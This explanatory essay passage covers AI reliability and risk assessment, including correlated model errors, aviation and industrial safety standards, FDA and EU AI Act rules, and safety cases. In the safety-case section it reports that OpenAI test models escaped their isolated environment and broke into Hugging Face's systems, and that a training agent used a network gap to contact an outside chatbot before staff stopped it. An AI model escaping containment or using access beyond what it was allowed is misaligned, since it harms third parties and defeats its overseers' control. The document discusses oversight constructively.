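The yearly losses calculated for A and B assumed independent errors. That assumption is doubtful when one model makes all the decisions, because a weakness that causes an error in one case may cause the same error in thousands. Suppose a model makes *N* decisions, each with a probability *p* of an error that costs *L*, and the errors on any two decisions have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the total loss is

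$$N L^2 p(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

The variance grows in proportion to *N* if errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), and to *N*² if they all coincide (*ρ* = 1). The table shows both cases for 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of a $1 error.

| Correlation between errors | Average total loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $100 | $995 |

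Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors, which would be hard to detect in a test, makes the total loss ten times more variable. With a correlation of 1, the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Its average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes (the expected shortfall) is then $10,000, compared with roughly $130 if errors are independent.

Using several models from different companies is a limited remedy because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an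 average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A majority vote among models helps less than people might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

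Estimates based on pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs implied that this would happen on about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 cases, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

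The same problem weakens the common practice of having one model check another. If two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two systems that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 1.7% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

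*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 models from five families to estimate whether each model judged a statement to be true. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The paper concludes that a checker's own accuracy matters more than its family. This may be less true of more accurate models, because by the paper's formula, the same drop in correlation would cut joint errors by about a quarter for two models with 5% error rates.

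*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that relying on a single algorithm for all decisions of one type is less of a problem than people suppose. Its case is about matters such as whether the same people are shut out everywhere, but the argument about losses partly supports the same conclusion. Correlation between errors doesn't change the average loss, while replacing the best model with several worse ones increases it. Using several models is worthwhile mainly when many simultaneous errors do more harm than the same errors spread over time, for example by bankrupting a company or filling every intensive care bed in a city.

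### Whether to rely on such estimates

All of these methods would miss a failure that nobody had thought of, such as Dietterich's potato in the tail pipe. Extrapolation assumes that unseen failures continue the pattern of those already measured. Importance sampling and stress tests reach only the failures that a person knew how to look for or a search program was designed to find.

The best argument for using the estimates anyway is that a company has to decide whether to release a system, and ignoring rare failures means assuming they never happen. A rough estimate can be enough to decide. Suppose an agent earns $1 per action and a catastrophic error would cost $10 million, so it breaks even at about one such error per 10 million actions. If the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, the agent would be too dangerous to release even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, because the true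 rate would still be ten times the break-even rate.

A low estimate is weak evidence that a system is safe, although a high one is a good reason to hold it back. If the estimate is 1 in 20 million, a tenfold error would turn a profit into a heavy loss. Errors of that size are common even in the favourable tests by Jones and colleagues. An estimate of 1 in 10 billion leaves more room for error, but it covers only the kinds of failure that the tester measured. An overlooked kind could raise the total by any amount and cannot lower it.

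Companies may be tempted to use low estimates as proof of safety. They have some freedom to produce low estimates because the result depends on the choice of prompts, risk score and method. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as guarantees.

Developers can detect some of the errors after release. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest probability of failure among real requests as they arrive. If it rises faster than forecast, the developer can restrict the system before the first harmful reply. This works only if the probability rises before the failure occurs and the score used to estimate it measures the right kind of harm.

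## Standards that ask for more evidence as harm grows

A company that wants to release a product has a reason to interpret an uncertain risk estimate in its own favor. In industries where failures have long killed people, such as chemicals and aviation, regulators and standards bodies therefore set some requirements in advance. Engineers first work out how much harm a failure could do, and that determines how much evidence they must produce.

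### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as closing a valve when tank pressure gets too high. Ladkin lists how often a function may fail at each level.

| Level | Failures per demand, for systems that act only when needed | Failures per hour, for systems in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
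| 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

To assign a level, engineers compare how often an accident would happen without the safety function with how often they will accept it. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every five years, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a shutdown system, the tank would burst about once every 500 years. If a burst could kill several workers and the company accepts at most one in 100,000 years, the shutdown system may fail no more than once in 200 demands, which puts it in level 2. If nobody worked near the tank, the company might accept a burst every 10,000 years. The system could then fail once in 20 demands, and level 1 would be enough.

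These limits cover the whole function, including its sensors and valves. Ladkin points out that they concern random failures, such as a worn-out relay. IEC 61508 sets no numerical limit for software because it treats software faults as systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same failure every time. Instead, it rates development techniques for each level. At level 4 it highly recommends very thorough code testing and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design has a required property. At level 1 engineers can omit most of this. The standard also advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above 1.

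A company that buys ready-made software may use the software's operating record as evidence, but Ladkin considers the standard's statistical guidance unhelpful. One of his examples is a program with a maintenance mode that engineers open with a particular combination of inputs. The developer's records don't normally include that mode. If a new customer's equipment produces the same combination, the program stops performing its normal function, even though its long record of success was genuine.

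### Software levels in aviation

Aviation regulators classify each possible failure of an aircraft system by its worst effect. The software standard DO-178C sets a matching level, from E up to A, and developers must meet more objectives at the higher levels.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Parts of the code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
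| Catastrophic | below 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| Hazardous | below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision |
| Major | below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set amount |
| None | none | E | 0 | No set amount |

Regulators derived the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 separate failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the target for each one and still have ten times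 the allowed accident rate.

Since no developer can test for a billion hours, aviation relies on rules about design and development. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, so critical systems need backups. Developers must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and at level A someone other than the programmer must verify much of the work. The coverage rule for level A requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can satisfy the rule.

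These standards depend on rating the harm correctly. In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing rated unintended activation of one flight-control program as only "major" in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The program used one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, two aircraft crashed after the sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could bring down the plane.

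The rules also fit machine learning poorly. A neural network does the same arithmetic on every image, so testing one image can run every statement in the code while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned. Nobody can link a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog" to particular numbers among the millions in the model.

### Whether good process supports the number

DO-178C warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from a software level. Critics conclude that the rules have no real connection to the billion-hour target, and that a level A program has a good development history but an unknown failure rate. Defenders reply that airliners are extremely safe, and that investigators have blamed wrong requirements, as on the 737 MAX, much more often than code that did not meet its requirements.

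The safety record is good evidence for the method, but it covers too few flight hours to show that a system meets the target failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini imagined a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even if one of the fleet's systems never failed catastrophically in that time, the record would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 33 million hours, some 30 times the target of about 1 in a billion.

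Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby have proposed using process evidence differently, to support the claim that a program has no dangerous faults. If engineers have good reason to be 99% sure of that, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from that program, however long it flies. Reviews and proofs support this kind of claim more naturally than they support a failure rate. But the approach works best for small programs that someone can check completely, and it is hardly ever available for machine learning. Every image classifier gets some pictures wrong, so nobody can claim that one is free of faults. Its developers have to measure how often it fails, or surround it with something simpler that they can check.

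### The FDA's draft on AI in drug development

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way of matching evidence to harm specifically for AI. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, but not models used for drug discovery or for office tasks that don't affect patients.

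Under the draft, a drug company first defines the question the model will help answer, then the model's exact role and what other evidence the company will use. It then rates the model's risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision. The company then plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. The higher the risk, the stricter the pass mark and the more detail the FDA may request.

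In one of the draft's examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from lab results and other starting characteristics, and to send those at low risk home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high, and the model belongs in the highest risk class.

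The draft stops the example there because the right tests depend on the drug. Suppose the company wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people sent home to have the reaction. By the rule of three, it needs records of about 3,000 past participants whom the model would have sent home, none of whom had the reaction. Many drugs have no such records at that stage. The company could reduce the model's influence by letting people go home only if a doctor who examines them separately also agrees.

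The FDA's draft guidance gives the example of Drug B, an injection sold in vials. A camera system checks how full each vial is, and staff also measure a sample from every batch. The FDA rates the consequence of an error as high but the camera system's influence on the decision as low, which makes the risk medium. That rating is reasonable for a fault that affects a whole batch, but less so for one that affects only a few vials. If 10 of 10,000 vials are underfilled and staff measure 50 at random, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains none of the underfilled vials, so the camera is nearly the only check on them.

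The best part of the FDA's draft guidance is defining the use before rating the model, because the same model can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. But the draft gives no numerical pass mark, so a company and the FDA would have to agree on one each time. The guidance is also not binding. In July 2026 the US health department's website still listed it as a draft, and no final version appears to have followed.

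### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is no more precise about numbers. Its class of high-risk systems includes software for hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. Michigan's fraud system would have belonged to this class, but a film recommender does not. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their use. In the instructions, providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it. The systems must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by having backups. Those that keep learning in use must limit the risk that their biased outputs distort what they learn next.

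Another article requires providers to choose their measures and thresholds before they test, which would have helped with several of the problems in the sepsis studies. Technical standards are meant to spell out what "appropriate" involves, and delays in writing them were one reason the EU postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, companies can sell most of these systems in Europe without meeting Article 15.

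### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to cover whatever is unusual about a particular system, which a list of required techniques can leave out. Britain has required a safety case for each offshore oil platform since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent delete duplicate customer records. The company's main claim is that fewer than one deletion in a million will permanently destroy a record it needs. It argues that such a loss can happen only if the agent deletes the wrong record and the backup then fails.

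| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer might doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the wrong record less than once in 1,000 deletions | 3,000 test deletions without an error | Planted duplicates may be easier to spot than real ones |
| The backup fails less than once in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 successful restorations | The test may have left out records changed since the last backup |
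| The two failures are independent | Access settings that keep the agent away from the backups | One disk fault could affect both |

Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but only if the third step holds. If the agent can delete the backups too, the evidence supports a limit of only one in 1,000. Laying out the argument this way lets a reviewer see which assumption matters most. A smaller weakness also becomes visible. Each test result holds with 95% confidence, so the two together guarantee only about 90% confidence.

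In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then turned to safety cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under these guidelines, several senior managers review each case and any of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

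OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The evidence has to change between stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet trust a model's own behaviour to prevent harm. After release, the model's behaviour and the filters around it matter more.

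On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case that relied on this ability would also need evidence of how quickly staff give the order.

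### What critics say of safety cases

The oldest objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to think so. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on program versions with John Knight, has argued that safety cases encourage engineers to look for confirming evidence when they should be looking for ways the system could fail. The official review of a British accident supports this objection. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

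In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects companies to continue dangerously with the reviewers' approval. Westover also argues that blocking only dangerous releases may come too late and ignores other risks, such as the theft of a company's research.

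OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, since they apply before training as well as before release, but they don't address the complaint about evidence. A safety case based on isolation doesn't require proof that the model itself is safe, but models got past OpenAI's isolation in July and again in September. The managers with vetoes also work for the company that wants the training run. The deletion agent is a much easier case because the harm it can do is limited and each step can be tested. For the most capable models, a safety case is more useful for finding gaps in the evidence than for certifying that the evidence is complete.

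### An absolute limit or the human record

Safety standards also differ in whether they judge a system against a fixed limit or against current human practice. Aviation sets an absolute limit, whatever a pilot would have done, while the Swedish screening trial compared AI-supported reading with the radiologists' existing practice. The choice matters most when people do the job badly, because a system can then do better than they do and still fail to meet an absolute limit.

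In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for releasing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing cars that are 10% safer with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of possible futures they considered, and the difference could exceed half a million lives over several decades. Early release saves more lives because it replaces worse drivers sooner and because cars on the road supply the data used to improve later ones.

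About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. If driverless cars did a fifth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 740 lives a year, or 7,400 over ten years. Cars that were 90% safer would save about 6,660 a year. If early crashes turned the public against driverless cars and delayed the 90% safer cars by just over a year, the delay would cancel the whole ten-year gain. Kalra and Groves's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how people react to crashes. Peng Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that people in China would tolerate driverless cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

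The average driver is also a questionable standard. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, sober drivers have a death rate about 30% below the average, and a car 10% safer than average would be nearly 30% deadlier than a sober driver. Total deaths might fall while a careful driver who switched became less safe.

By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to prove that self-driving cars have a death rate 10% below that of human drivers. No company can drive that far before release, so regulators can't use deaths alone to enforce a rule that permits cars once they are 10% safer. A much larger advantage is easier to prove, as Waymo's injury record shows, and it leaves a margin for errors in the human benchmark.

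Human parity is the better standard for ordinary errors when the alternative is a person doing the same work, because demanding more would prolong harm that the system could prevent. It is weaker when one fault can affect thousands of users at once, since human drivers don't all make the same mistake at the same time. It can't be applied to tasks that no person does. A regulator can require a system to cause less harm on average than people do and also set a fixed limit on the largest loss it could cause.

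### The organisation around the system

An AI system can pass every test and still do harm if the people around it ignore warnings or fix problems slowly. Dietterich argues that in risky uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Researchers use this term for groups, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, that do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents.

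Karl Weick and colleagues identified five habits that high-reliability organisations share. They treat small failures and near misses as warnings, distrust simple explanations, closely monitor day-to-day operations, practise recovering from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Dietterich adds that the AI must also detect when something is unusual and alert people to it. If an organisation can't work this way, it should not use AI where errors are catastrophic. Michigan's unemployment agency had almost none of these habits when it used an automated system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud and treated a failure to respond as proof.

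The evidence for the five habits is weaker than a measured failure rate. Researchers found them mainly by studying organisations that already had good records, so they can't say how much each habit reduces accidents. But an inspector can check for some of the habits directly. If an AI agent handles 100,000 cases a year and tests suggest that it comes close to a serious error once in every 1,000, its owner should have about 100 near misses on file for each year, and an empty file would suggest that nobody is looking for them.
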